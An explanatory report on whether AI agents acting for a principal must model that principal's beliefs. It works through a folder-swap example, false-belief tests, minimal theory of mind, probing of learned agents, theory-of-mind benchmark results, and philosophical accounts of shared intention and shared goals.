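# Whether AI agents can pursue a delegated goal without modelling what their principal believes

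## Delegation, intent and theory of mind

In delegation, one party, the principal, gives a task to another, the agent, who acts on the principal's behalf. Employers delegate to employees and clients to lawyers. People now also delegate to AI agents, systems built on a language model that can send email, edit files, book travel and run code. The principal usually describes the task in a sentence or two, and the wording depends on what the principal wants and believes. Some of those beliefs may be false. Anyone who builds such agents must therefore ask whether an agent can serve a person's goal without keeping track of what that person believes.

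The word "principal" comes from economics, where a principal delegates work to an agent who has information the principal lacks. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply this framework to AI in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They use the economists' term "agency loss" for the gap between the outcome the principal intended and what the system does. They argue that unequal information is harmless if the agent reports truthfully and its incentives match the principal's, but dangerous when their goals also conflict. A mistaken instruction can also cause agency loss, because an agent that has no conflicting goal and hides nothing may still carry out an order based on an outdated view of the world.

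AI developers have adopted the term "principal". *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, defines principals as the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. These are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should consider the interests of the other side in a negotiation, but that side is not a principal. A principal does not have to be human, since one copy of Claude can instruct others.

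In the textbook definition given by *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026), agents act, observe the effects of their actions and use that feedback to adapt. A learned agent is one whose behaviour comes from training. An engineer who writes an agent by hand chooses whether to include a variable for what the user believes, and can point to it in the code. Nobody writes such a variable into a learned agent, so researchers have to find out after training whether something inside it serves the same purpose.

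### Instruction and intent

Suppose a man writing a birthday card for his sister asks an assistant for "a word that means happy" (the request, though not the card, is one of Anthropic's examples). Taken literally, he has asked for one word. He probably wants a few words to choose from, and his further purpose is to please his sister with the card.

The instruction is the wording the principal uses to hand over the task. The delegated goal is the outcome he wants and has delegated to the assistant, which here is a choice of suitable words for the card. Intent is that same outcome, understood as what he was trying to obtain by giving the instruction, whether or not his words capture it. He has not delegated the finished card, so an assistant that wrote and posted it would have gone too far.

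Developers try to avoid both errors. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, directs the assistant to consider underlying intent as well as literal wording, and forbids it to pursue goals that the instructions neither state nor logically dictate. One of its examples of a misunderstood task is an assistant deleting all the files when a user says "clean up my desktop".

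Both of these people have left part of what they want unsaid, and an agent with a better goal model, meaning a representation of what the principal wants, could infer the rest. Neither person is wrong about any fact, and instructions that rest on a factual mistake raise a different problem.

### Belief and desire

A belief is something a person takes to be true, a desire is something the person wants to be true, and the two affect action in different ways. *A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (Mao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who walks to a fridge, opens it, looks inside and closes it again. Hunger explains why he went looking for food, but to explain why he went to the fridge, we also have to say that he thought there might be food in it. If he had been just as hungry but believed the food was in the cupboard, he would have gone there instead.

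Mao and colleagues describe an experiment that measures this. People and computer models watch from above as a figure crosses a campus to buy lunch. Food trucks can park in two places, either place may be empty, and the walker can see only part of the ground at a time. From a single path, the observers have to infer how much the walker likes each truck and where the walker thought the trucks were. A walker who passes one truck, goes far enough to see the other parking place and then turns back was probably hoping for a truck that was not there, and the detour looks pointless unless the observer considers what the walker believed.

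Inferring beliefs and desires from an action is uncertain because many pairs of belief and desire can explain the same action. Someone who heads for an empty parking place may want the truck that usually parks there, or may want a different truck and have confused the two places. Giving an instruction is also an action, so the same uncertainty applies. If the belief behind an instruction is false or out of date, there is a belief-reality mismatch.

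### The false-belief test

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires and other mental states to others and to use those attributions. Its best-known test is based on a method that the psychologists Wimmer and Perner published in 1983. Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith gave the test its familiar form in 1985, using two dolls named Sally and Anne.

Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves the room. While she is out, Anne moves the marble to her own box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks a child who has been watching where Sally will look for the marble. The right answer is the basket. The experimenter also asks where the marble really is and where it was at the start, to check that the child followed the story. A child who answers "the basket" only because she missed the move will get the marble's real location wrong. According to Mao and colleagues, children begin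 to understand false beliefs at about three or four, and the ability becomes fully stable only at five or six.

The test works only if Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child with no understanding of Sally's mind could have passed by saying where it was. Sally's desire stays the same throughout. A child who understands only that Sally wants her marble, and who knows it is in the box, will expect her to go to the box.

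Researchers have adapted the test for machines, often by swapping objects instead of moving one. In one version, which Mao and colleagues attribute to Rabinowitz and colleagues, a simulated agent prefers blue objects but must first visit another spot. The experimenters then swap the location of its preferred object, and a neural network watching the agent must predict whether it will head for the old location or the new one.

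### The folder case

The child only has to predict what Sally will do. An assistant may have to act for someone in Sally's position.

Ana believes a contract is in folder A and an old draft is in folder B. While she is away, a colleague swaps the two files. Ana comes back and, without opening either folder, tells her agent to send the client "the file in folder A". The agent can read both folders and a log that records the swap and shows that Ana was away when it happened.

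A principal may tell an agent to send a client the document in folder A, mistakenly believing that it is the current draft. An agent that follows only her words will send the old draft, so the client will get the wrong document even though the agent did what she said.

An agent that models Ana's goal but nothing else about her mind does no better if the instruction is its only evidence of that goal. Ana asked for the file in folder A, which is the draft, so the agent concludes that she wants the client to have the draft. It interprets her request using the actual contents of the folders, but she was relying on her memory of them. The agent could succeed if it had learnt the goal from another source. If Ana had written that morning that the client must have the contract by noon, the same agent could search for the contract, find it in folder B and send it without representing her mistake.

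An agent with a belief model also represents what the principal believes, separately from what the agent itself believes. Some of these models are much richer than others. Such an agent can represent both that folder A contains the draft and that Ana thinks it contains the contract, so it can interpret her instruction as referring to the contract. It can then send the file from folder B or, since nobody can reliably recall an email, tell her about the swap and ask first. The model is also useful for other instructions. Suppose Ana adds, "and delete the one in folder B." She means the draft, but the file now in folder B may be the only copy of the contract.

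If the colleague had told Ana about the swap, the right answer would be the opposite. Her words and the folders would be the same, but she would want the client to have the draft, and an agent that "corrected" her would send the wrong file. The agent therefore needs evidence about what Ana has seen or heard, and one can calculate how strong that evidence must be before the agent should depart from her words.

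### How assistants learn to follow instructions

Developers train language-model assistants in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that often runs to trillions of tokens. Next, it learns to imitate examples of good responses written by people or larger models. Developers then train it on human feedback. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set the pattern with InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and reinforcement learning then adjusted the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. The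 contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size about 85% of the time. According to van Duijn and colleagues, current pipelines often add preferences from another AI model and, for mathematics and code, rewards from automatic checks such as whether a program compiles.

No step in this sequence uses the principal's beliefs as an explicit training signal. The signal is the next token, a sample response, a ranking or a passed check. Beliefs can still influence the signal through the people who produce it. Ouyang and colleagues asked their contractors to infer what the writer of each prompt intended, and a contractor who did this well would sometimes have noticed that the writer was mistaken. Even so, the researchers list a failure to detect instructions with false premises among InstructGPT's remaining errors.

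Written behaviour policies come closer. The *Model Spec* calls for special care when a user may have "mistyped or misremembered something", which is close to Ana's situation, and tells the assistant to lean towards asking before any potentially costly action. But the policy describes conduct without specifying what produces it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the policy as an interface rather than an implementation, and warns that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, then behave differently in new situations. An assistant that checks with Ana before sending the file may be tracking her belief about folder A. It may equally have learned to ask before sending any attachment, in which case it will be just as likely to ask when she is right.

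### Necessary, useful, or a product of training

Whether an agent needs a model of its principal's beliefs is a separate question from whether such a model would help it, or whether training would produce one. Training might produce belief models that agents don't strictly need, or fail to produce ones that would help a great deal.

If a belief model is necessary, then no possible agent could reliably achieve what its principals intend without one. A claim that broad needs a general argument, and one good counterexample defeats it. For example, an agent could show Ana the first page of each file, wait for her to choose, and send the right document without any record of what she believed. Anyone who defends the claim has to explain why this agent is not a counterexample, perhaps because it left the hard part of the job to Ana.

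Whether a belief model is useful depends on how often principals are mistaken, how much harm a wrong action does, and how easily the agent can ask. *Beyond Words* (2026) introduces a benchmark in which simulated users hold mistaken beliefs about their situation. The language models it tested often failed to identify the cause of the mistake, and they tended to prioritize following the instruction over correcting the user's belief. This result shows a weakness in the assistants, but showing that a belief model is the remedy would require comparing agents that have one with agents that handle the same users by other means, such as routine questions.

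Whether training produces a belief model without explicitly requiring one is a factual question about particular systems, and *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes it as contested for language models. Most of the evidence comes from written versions of the Sally and Anne story. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) summarises the common finding that models show some sensitivity to what a character believes, but perform worse than humans and fail when experimenters make minor changes to the story. The studies behind that summary date from 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about the newest models. They also test behaviour, and some early benchmarks of this type contained regularities that could let a model answer correctly without following anyone's beliefs.

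## What counts as modelling a principal's beliefs

Several different mechanisms inside an agent could lead it to send Ana's client the contract, and not all of them involve keeping track of what Ana believes. They fall into five grades, ordered roughly by how much each requires of the agent.

1. A cue rule links something the agent can observe directly to an action: if the principal was away when the files moved, use the old locations.
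2. Registration is a record of what a person has come across and where: Ana last saw the contract in folder A.
3. A decodable state is a pattern of activity inside the agent from which a researcher can read off what Ana believes, whether or not the agent uses it.
4. A causal state is a decodable state that also drives the agent's behaviour, so that changing the state changes which file goes to the client.
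5. An explicit attribution is either a variable that a programmer has labelled as Ana's belief or a statement by the agent such as "Ana thinks the contract is in folder A".

One agent can fit several of these descriptions. For example, a program might store registrations in a labelled variable and use them to choose a file.

### Cue rules and the behaviour-reading problem

The cue rule passes the folder case. The log shows that Ana was away during the swap, so the agent uses the old locations and sends the contract. The same rule would pass the Sally-Anne test. But it doesn't represent anything Ana believes, since it only connects an absence to a choice of file.

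Psychologists who study animals ran into this difficulty with chimpanzees. *How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind* (Butterfill and Apperly, 2013) describes an experiment by Hare, Call and Tomasello in which a low-ranking chimpanzee could see where some food was. A dominant rival either could not see the food being hidden, or saw it being hidden but did not see it being moved later. In both cases, the low-ranking chimpanzee went for the food more often than when the rival had seen where the food ended up.

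For any single success by the chimpanzee, someone can write a rule based on visible cues that would have produced it, even if the chimpanzee did not understand what its rival knew. This is the behaviour-reading problem. It arises because nobody can see a belief, so an animal that attributes one has to start from something visible, such as a barrier between the rival and the food. A sceptic can always propose that the animal predicted the rival's behaviour directly from the barrier. Povinelli and Vonk (2003), in *Chimpanzee minds*, accept that chimpanzees form concepts about regularities in behaviour, but argue that the explanation does not improve if we add that they think about mental states. Povinelli and Vonk (2004), in *We Don't Need a Microscope to Explore the Chimpanzee's Mind*, present the choice as one between a system that reasons about behaviour alone and one that reasons about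 both behaviour and mental states.

In Brains' *Symposium on Butterfill and Apperly’s “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”*, an online discussion of the paper, the philosopher Cameron Buckner objected that if theorists can invent a rule for nearly any result, the behaviour-reading account is too open-ended to test. He credited Robert Lurz with one of its clearest versions. Lurz had found a behaviour-reading explanation even for an experiment that Povinelli had proposed, by supposing that animals track their own line of gaze as well as others'.

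Butterfill and Apperly imagine, as a limiting case, a demon that knows everyone's entire history of behaviour and every regularity governing it. The demon could predict what anyone will do next without a theory of mind. No language model knows that much, but its training text contains far more examples of people leaving a room and coming back to look in the wrong place than any chimpanzee has seen. The model could have learned a great many rules linking cues to behaviour, so a correct answer about one more absent person is weak evidence that it has learned anything else.

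### A new route to the same belief

If the colleague texts Ana about the swap before she returns, the draft becomes the right file to send. The agent with the cue rule still sees that she was away, so it uses the old locations and sends the contract.

An engineer could add a rule about text messages, but the colleague might have left a note on Ana's desk or mentioned the swap in a meeting. Suppose Ana could learn of the swap in five ways and give four kinds of instruction whose meaning depends on whether she knows. An agent built from cue rules may need twenty links, one for each pairing. An agent that keeps a single record of what Ana thinks needs nine, with five leading into the record and four leading out. Adding a sixth way would take four more links in the first agent and one in the second. Psychologists call such a record an intervening variable.

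The test also works in reverse. Suppose the colleague texts Ana that he has swapped the files but never gets round to it. She now has a false belief, and will ask for "the file in folder B" when she wants the contract. A rule based on absence would not detect this, because she has missed nothing and every file is where she left it.

Buckner similarly suggested that an animal represents a mental state if it has an open-ended ability to learn new cues as signs of that state, because no fixed set of cues can explain such an ability. In the same discussion, the philosopher Tad Zawidzki suggested looking at which events an observer treats as equivalent. Looking straight at some food and glancing at it over one's shoulder are different movements, but both give access to the same fact. An agent that treats the text message, the note and the meeting alike is grouping events by what Ana learns from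 them.

Some evidence of this comes from infants. Butterfill and Apperly write in *Joint Action & the Emergence of Mindreading* that when one-year-olds predict what a mistaken person will do, they take into account what others have told that person. They also help differently depending on whether the person's belief is true.

It is harder to be sure that a route is new to a language model, because its training text certainly included people learning things from text messages. A tester could invent a convention, such as one where everyone in Ana's office knows that a green sticker on the door means someone has swapped the contents of the two folders. The log would then show that Ana walked past the sticker. If an agent responds correctly to the sticker, the text message and the text message about a swap that never happened, across many kinds of instruction, that is good evidence that it tracks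 what Ana thinks. The evidence is still only behavioural, and the demon would also pass these tests.

### Registration and minimal theory of mind

Butterfill and Apperly looked for something between cue rules and a full understanding of belief. In their example, someone who has never heard of toxins can avoid most poisonous food by rejecting anything that smells foul. She tracks toxicity, within limits, by representing odour. Butterfill and Apperly ask whether a creature could similarly track beliefs by representing something simpler that would usually lead it to the right expectations about a believer.

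Some experiments suggest that adults track beliefs automatically. In one, people took longer to locate a ball when an onlooker was wrong about where it was, even though the onlooker had nothing to do with their task. Other experiments suggest that reasoning about beliefs uses up attention and working memory. If both findings hold, people may have two ways of tracking beliefs, one of which requires much less attention and working memory than the other.

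The cheap way, which they call minimal theory of mind, rests on four principles.

- Bodily movements form units directed at goals, where a goal is simply the outcome that the movements function to bring about.
- People can act on an object as part of a goal only if they have encountered it, which roughly means that it has been near enough, well enough lit and not hidden behind anything.
- A person registers an object at a location if she most recently encountered it there. The registration is correct if the object is still there, and she needs a correct one to succeed.
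- A person will act as if the object were where she registers it, even if it has moved.

With the last principle, registration can stand in for false belief. In the folder case, Ana registers the contract in folder A and the draft in folder B. The agent looks up which file she registers in folder A, finds that it is the contract and sends it. If she adds "and delete the one in folder B", the agent uses the same record to identify the draft, so it does not delete the contract. An agent with a cue rule for sending files would have needed a second rule for deleting them.

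Ana has only read in the text message that the contract is in folder B. She has never encountered it there, so on a strict interpretation of registration she still registers it in folder A, and the agent sends the wrong file. John Michael raised this kind of case in the Brains discussion, citing an infant study in which somebody tells a person that an object has moved. Butterfill answered that registration must have several possible sources if it is to explain how infants succeed, much as belief does not come only from perception. Michael then asked what still constrained registration. This matters to engineers too, because a registration that anything can update is quite similar to a belief.

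Butterfill and Apperly say the remaining difference lies in signature limits, their term for mistakes that a creature will make if it has only the minimal theory. Registration is a relation between a person and an actual object. Suppose Mitch doesn't know that Charly and Samantha are the same woman. He can believe that Charly is in Baltimore without believing that Samantha is. But if he registers Charly in Baltimore, he also registers Samantha there, because they are the same person.

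The same confusion can arise with office files. Suppose Ana thinks "the June contract" and "the Henderson agreement" are two documents, when they are two names for one file. She tells her agent to send the first and delete the second. An agent limited to registrations can relate her only to the one actual file, so it cannot represent her as thinking there are two or explain why she is ordering the deletion of a file she wants to keep. It would also struggle if she asked for an appendix that nobody ever wrote, since registrations cannot relate her to an object that has never existed. It also cannot represent beliefs involving quantities, such as a belief that every file in folder B is out of date.

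In *Commentary on Butterfill and Apperly’s “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind?”*, Zawidzki doubts that experiments can find these limits. One of Butterfill and Apperly's proposed tests uses a puppet that looks like one person from one side and like someone else from the other. An infant who understands that an onlooker takes it for two puppets would seem to have grasped a false belief about identity. Zawidzki replies that the infant may see the two faces as two objects stuck together and assume that the onlooker has failed to notice the join. A software agent could do something similar by keeping an entry for each file name and a link between them that Ana has not seen. Whether the agent fails such a test therefore depends on how it divides the world into objects, which is hard to tell from outside.

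Two further objections concern whether registration involves the mind at all. Spaulding (2013), in *Commentary on “How to Construct a Minimal Theory of Mind”*, argues that a defender of behaviour rules could accept all the principles. The rule "People look for objects where they last left them" already relates a person, an object and a place, and registration does little more. Zawidzki adds that the contrast between tracking and representing depends on one's theory of representation. On Ruth Millikan's theory, a creature that evolved to use odour to avoid toxins represents toxicity, so a creature that evolved to use registration to anticipate what believers will do might represent belief. Butterfill and Apperly had defended registration as mental partly because it is an intervening variable, but Butterfill conceded in the online discussion that this is not enough, since something a person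 has swallowed can also link one piece of behaviour to another.

For delegation, the classification matters less than which of the principal's mistakes the agent can handle. Registration with several sources covers mistakes about where things are, and probably many others about their properties, and it is much easier to compute than full reasoning about beliefs. Apperly pointed out in the same discussion that almost any information might bear on what someone believes, so a program that reasons about beliefs in full needs some way to limit its search. He hoped the minimal theory could make a simple version manageable, but admitted that it does not yet specify the simplifications a working program would need.

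### Looking inside the agent

An engineer can tell whether a hand-written program stores registrations by reading its code, but a learned agent has no labelled parts, so researchers look for decodable states instead. They typically record the agent's internal activity over many scenarios and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from that activity whether Ana thinks the contract is in folder A.

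A successful probe shows little by itself about whether an agent models Ana's belief. An agent that has read the log has information that Ana was away when the files moved, and her belief can be inferred from that. If she is mistaken in exactly the training scenarios where she was absent, the probe may be detecting her absence instead of her belief. Scenarios with the text message would distinguish her absence from her mistaken belief. Even if the agent's internal state does match her belief, the agent may not use that state when choosing a file.

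Researchers can test whether the state is causal by overwriting it. They leave the log and the folders unchanged, replace the internal activity pattern for "Ana thinks the contract is in A" with the one for "Ana thinks it is in B", and check whether the agent now sends the other file. If the state represents Ana's view rather than the agent's own, the agent should still give the same answer about where the contract is. The test also needs the text message, because a state that represented only Ana's absence could also affect which file the agent sends.

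Explicit belief attributions are the easiest to observe but may be the least informative. Butterfill and Apperly suggest asking subjects why a character searched in the wrong place, since an answer that mentions what he thought goes beyond predicting his behaviour. This is reasonable with children, but language models can produce convincing explanations that have little to do with how they reached their answers. For example, an assistant could write that Ana thinks the contract is in folder A and still send the draft.

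### Literal and functional theory of mind

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, measured a gap of this kind between what models can report and what they do. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict another agent's behaviour, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt to that agent by responding rationally to its behaviour.

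They define the first by its error. Suppose a partner takes actions *a* over *T* steps and the model predicts actions *â*. The literal loss is

$$L_{\text{literal}} = D\big(\phi(a_1,\dots,a_T),\ \phi(\hat a_1,\dots,\hat a_T)\big)$$

Here *D* is a measure of distance and *φ* picks out what to compare. In the experiments *φ* leaves the actions as they are, but it could also extract the beliefs or intentions behind them. The functional measure is regret, the reward the agent loses by not playing the best possible response to this particular partner:

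$$\Delta_{\text{functional}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (r_t^{*} - r_t)$$

In this formula *r\** is the reward from the best response and *r* is the reward the agent actually got.

The first experiment used Rock, Paper, Scissors. Each model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move, scoring 1 point for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. A player who works out the pattern should win almost every round, while one who chooses at random will fall about 1 point per round short of the best possible score, a shortfall called regret. The researchers also asked each model to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had always played the best reply to its own predictions. For comparison, they ran a simple tabular learner, which keeps a table of estimated payoffs for each move given what happened in the last round, and a predictor that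 counts how often each move occurs.

| Player | Correct predictions | Regret per round | Regret from best replies to its own predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular learner | 97.4% | 0.083 | 0.039 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.971 | 0.048 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.857 | 0.119 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.542 | 0.050 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.074 | 0.544 |

Llama 2 70B predicted the opponent almost perfectly but played little better than chance. Even when the researchers told Llama 3 70B which move its opponent was about to make, its regret was 0.238, nearly three times that of the tabular learner, which had to learn everything itself. In a repeated coordination game, Llama 3 70B's regret was 1.343 and the tabular learner's was 0.211. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they were 0.839 and 0.086.

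DeepSeek-R1 Distilled, a model trained to reason at length before answering, showed the opposite pattern, playing better than it could have by relying on its own predictions. It did not play reliably well with partners that responded to its moves. In the Prisoner's Dilemma its regret rose to 4.789 per round, compared with 0.248 for the tabular learner, although it beat that learner in the coordination game.

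All the models are open ones from early 2025 or before, so these scores are weak evidence of how well current assistants adapt. The opponents are also far simpler than Ana. A player that always chooses Rock, for example, has no beliefs to model. The experiments do show that a model can be good at either prediction or adaptation without being good at the other, since a few examples are enough to establish that.

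Functional success therefore does not imply a belief model. The tabular learner adapts well but contains only payoff estimates. Riemer and colleagues argue more generally that functional theory of mind does not require an explicit model of the other agent, because model-based and model-free reinforcement learning can express the same behaviour. Their argument concerns which behaviours are possible, so it leaves open whether an agent without a model would learn the right behaviour from a realistic amount of training, or would maintain it when Ana learns about the swap in a way the agent has never encountered.

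What we can infer from a success also depends on the test. Riemer and colleagues suggest taking the best response to one partner, using it on another partner from the same pool, and measuring the regret. With three fixed opponents in Rock, Paper, Scissors, the average regret is 1 per round, so a player has to adapt. We can apply the same measure to the folder case by counting 1 for sending the wrong file. If every Ana in the test is unaware of the swap, the average regret is 0, and an agent can score perfectly by always sending the file from the other folder. If half of them know about the swap, the average regret is 0.5, and an agent can't score perfectly by always sending the file from the same folder.

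Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, starts from understanding instead of reward. He defines machine theory of mind as the problem of learning a mapping

$$f: \mathcal{A} \times \mathcal{E} \to \mathcal{M}, \qquad m: \mathcal{E} \to \mathcal{O}$$

The mapping *f* takes an agent and its environment and returns a model *m*. This model takes an environment and returns "insights" about the agent, such as its intention, emotional state or likely next decision. In a second version, *f* takes only the agent or its class, and only *m* takes the environment. An assistant using this version would have a model of Ana, perhaps built from a model of office workers in general, and would give it the folders and the log to predict what she would think or do.

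Cuzzolin adds eight principles, including that the observer should keep updating its models, seek new evidence when a case is ambiguous and represent its own uncertainty. These would suit an assistant that asks Ana what she meant. But belief is only one of the possible insights, so a model that predicted only her next move would fit the formula, even though Cuzzolin also wants explanations of why people act as they do. The formula also doesn't require the observer to act on its insights, so Llama 2 could satisfy it while losing at Rock, Paper, Scissors.

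### The meaning of "belief model"

In the rest of this report, "belief model" without qualification means a causal state inside the agent that represents what the principal believes, is separate from the agent's own view, changes when the principal learns something by a new route, and affects what the agent does. This is the most useful definition for an agent that acts on someone's behalf.

A state from which Ana's beliefs can be decoded is not enough, because it may have no effect on which file the client receives. An explicit attribution is neither necessary nor sufficient. A learned agent could track Ana's beliefs without any labelled variable or statement, and it could state what she believes without acting on it. Registrations qualify if the agent updates them from several sources and uses them, although an agent with nothing richer will make mistakes when Ana thinks one file is two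 different files.

By this standard, an agent that asks Ana to confirm every attachment need not have a belief model, even if it serves her well. An agent that follows a long list of cue rules need not have one either, unless it still sends the right file when someone tells Ana about the swap in a way the list does not cover.

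## Whether a goal can be shared without attributing beliefs

Two people who carry a sofa upstairs together share a goal. Philosophers call this joint action, and they disagree about how much each person has to think about the other's mind to do it. If people can share a goal without thinking about each other's beliefs, an assistant might be able to share Ana's goal without thinking about her beliefs.

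### Bratman's account of shared intention

Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, compares two pairs of people walking down Fifth Avenue in New York. One pair is taking a walk together, while the other is two strangers keeping a suitable distance from each other. An onlooker might not be able to tell the pairs apart for a while. On the leading account, by the philosopher Michael Bratman, only the pair walking together has a shared intention.

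Bratman starts with what a shared intention does, which is to coordinate people's activities and planning and give them a framework for bargaining. *Joint Action and Development* (Butterfill, 2012) illustrates this with two people who intend to cook dinner together. They have to settle what to cook, bring ingredients that go together and prepare them in the right order.

In the version that Bratman published in 1993, two people share an intention to do something, J, if they meet three conditions:

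1. Each of them intends that they J.
2. Each intends that they J because of both of those intentions and in accordance with them, and by way of subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

An intention that we J is about what both of us will do, but not yet about anybody's mind. Condition 2 adds the requirements that concern the partner's mind. If I intend that we paint the house yellow and you intend that we paint it blue, we both intend to paint the house, but we don't share an intention because our subplans clash. I must also intend that your intention play a part in what we do. In Asarnow's example, someone fails to meet this requirement because he intends that you do your share, but plans to make sure of it by kidnapping you.

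Condition 3 adds thoughts about what the partner knows, since each person must know what the other intends, know that the other knows this, and so on. Bratman later added that each person's intention must depend on the other person keeping theirs, and that the two must respond to each other as they act.

These demands are heavy, but they concern the partners' intentions, not the contents of a folder. Ana and a human assistant could meet them all for the goal of getting the contract to the client even if only the assistant knew about the swap. Bratman's account therefore requires each partner to represent some of what the other knows, but it doesn't require the assistant to represent Ana's belief about the folder's contents, which causes the trouble in this case.

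Bratman now claims only that the conditions are sufficient for a shared intention, and he leaves room for other sets of conditions. Butterfill describes colleagues who often meet for lunch at a fixed time and place. They can coordinate by naming a day and following their routine, without intentions about each other's intentions. This stops working when the aim is new, the circumstances are unusual or the partner is unfamiliar, because each person then has to keep track of the other's plans. Even then, someone might manage for a while by tracking a stand-in for the other's intentions, much as one can track what people see by following their lines of sight. An agent that sends the same report every Friday can rely on routine as the lunch group does, but the colleague who swaps Ana's files ends the routine without telling her.

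The common-knowledge condition has attracted separate criticism. Blomberg (2016), in *Common Knowledge and Reductionism about Shared Agency*, argues that people do not need common knowledge to be jointly responsible for what they do, or to treat each other as partners rather than tools. According to *Joint action without and beyond planning*, philosophers have adopted the condition mainly to exclude some cases that do not seem to be genuine joint activity, and to explain why the coordination in joint activity is no accident. The need to exclude those cases disappears if the participants lack the concept of belief, and a weaker kind of openness, which requires only the concept of a goal, can explain the coordination. If this is right, beliefs about beliefs are the easiest part of Bratman's account to give up.

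### Butterfill's objection

Several psychologists say that children begin to act jointly around their first birthday. They tidy up toys with an adult, bounce a ball together on a large trampoline, or pull handles in sequence to make a toy dog sing. Michael Tomasello and his colleagues use the term "shared intentionality" for the capacity to take part in such activities with joint goals and commitments. They regard it as a source of what is distinctive about human thought, and claim that these activities help children understand minds. Several of them also define joint action as Bratman does.

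Butterfill objects that these claims conflict. An intention in Bratman's sense is part of a plan, and rational planners must make their intentions compatible. Someone who intends to visit an aunt and buy shoes in one evening must leave time for both. A child would need some grasp of how intentions work in this way to form intentions about a partner's intentions. Joint action would then presuppose much of the understanding it is supposed to help produce.

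Butterfill's objection depends on the claim that joint action helps children to understand minds, which he assumes and does not defend. He does not rest it on the age at which children can think about intentions, because psychologists dispute that age. The objection does not refute Bratman's account for cases that need planning, such as painting a house. Butterfill concludes that there must also be a simpler kind of joint action.

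### Shared goals

He builds it up from cases in which nobody thinks about a partner. Some ants trap large insects, which many workers then sting to death. Each ant's behaviour is organised around the same outcome, which is a common effect of what they all do. People can be in the same position. Thomas and Ilaria both move a boat, but Thomas, in a sulk, pulls one end towards the sea without noticing that Ilaria is pushing the other.

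A shared goal, in Butterfill's sense, is whatever coordinates people in such an activity by psychological means. His example is Amin and Bertram, who each want a large barrel in a boat. Either could load it alone, by throwing his arms around the middle and tilting back, but two people need to lift quite differently. Four conditions are together enough for them to share the goal, G:

- (a) There is one goal, G, and each agent's own actions are or will be directed to it.
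- (b) Each agent can identify each of the others in a way that does not depend on knowing the goal or the actions directed to it.
- (c) On balance, each agent expects each of the others she can identify to perform an action directed to G.
- (d) On balance, each agent expects G to occur as a common effect of all their actions directed to it, her own included.

The words "on balance" exclude agents who have these expectations but also stronger, conflicting ones. Condition (b) excludes two people in a crowd who each know that someone else intends to move the same table but don't know who.

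The expectations can be of the kind that psychologists measure by tracking where infants look, provided they also guide a range of actions sensibly. They do not have to be knowledge, and perhaps not even beliefs. Each agent has to represent the other's actions as aimed at an outcome, for instance by treating the outcome as the function of the action, but does not have to represent intentions, beliefs or any other mental state.

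Blomberg (2015), in *Shared Goals and Development*, argues from a counterexample that these conditions are too weak. A shared goal is supposed to lead people to choose means that suit acting together, and the pattern of goals and expectations cannot do this. Butterfill's barrel example can show how the pattern might fail. Suppose Amin and Bertram each expect the other to lift the barrel as if he were alone, and each plans only to steady it. Both are acting to get the barrel into the boat and expect their combined efforts to get it there, but neither is going to lift it.

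Blomberg proposes an amendment that he considers undemanding enough for the account to still apply to young children, and he does not conclude that the partners need a theory of mind. In the barrel case, it would help if each man expected the other to be aiming at a two-person lift, which is still an expectation about a goal.

Asarnow approaches the same question by imagining simple creatures and adding abilities one at a time. His "Creature 2" has beliefs and desires about how others behave, but cannot think about their minds. If it wants both partners to do J, it may also want its partner to have whatever the partner needs to do J, so it may encourage the partner or remove an obstacle. "Creature 3" can also have beliefs and desires about minds. It can want its partner to take part willingly, and want neither of them to do anything incompatible with what the other most desires. Asarnow argues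 that when such creatures act on these desires, they share agency as much as two planners do when they take a spontaneous walk together.

Creature 3's thoughts about its partner's mind are nearly all about desires. It needs beliefs about its partner's beliefs only to meet a final condition that everything is out in the open, which Asarnow accepts may be unnecessary. In this report's terms, Creature 3 needs a goal model to be a partner but may not need a belief model.

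Ana and her agent can also meet Butterfill's conditions, if giving an instruction counts as acting towards a goal. Ana gives the instruction so that the client will have the contract, the agent sends the contract, and each expects the other to contribute. But condition (a) requires the agent's actions to be directed to that goal. An agent that tries to send whatever is in folder A has a different goal, though Ana still expects it to pursue hers. The account describes how two parties can coordinate around a goal once both have it, but leaves open how an agent finds out what the goal is when its only evidence is a mistaken instruction.

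### "Your goal is my goal"

People often work out someone's goal by watching what they do. Butterfill (2012), in *Interacting mindreaders*, proposes that an observer may conclude that an action is aimed at some outcome if the action is normally a means to it, no much better means is available, people typically want it, and no other outcome fits as well. When somebody reaches for a toy duck on an open table, these conditions are enough for an observer to identify the goal without thinking about the person's beliefs.

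False beliefs interfere with this method. Suppose there are two closed boxes, with an owl in the north one and a cat in the south one. You want the cat, and you reach for the north box because you believe the cat is there. Ayesha, who is watching, has good reason to think you know where the cat is, so she concludes that you want the owl. An agent that interprets Ana's instruction by what the folders actually contain makes a similar mistake.

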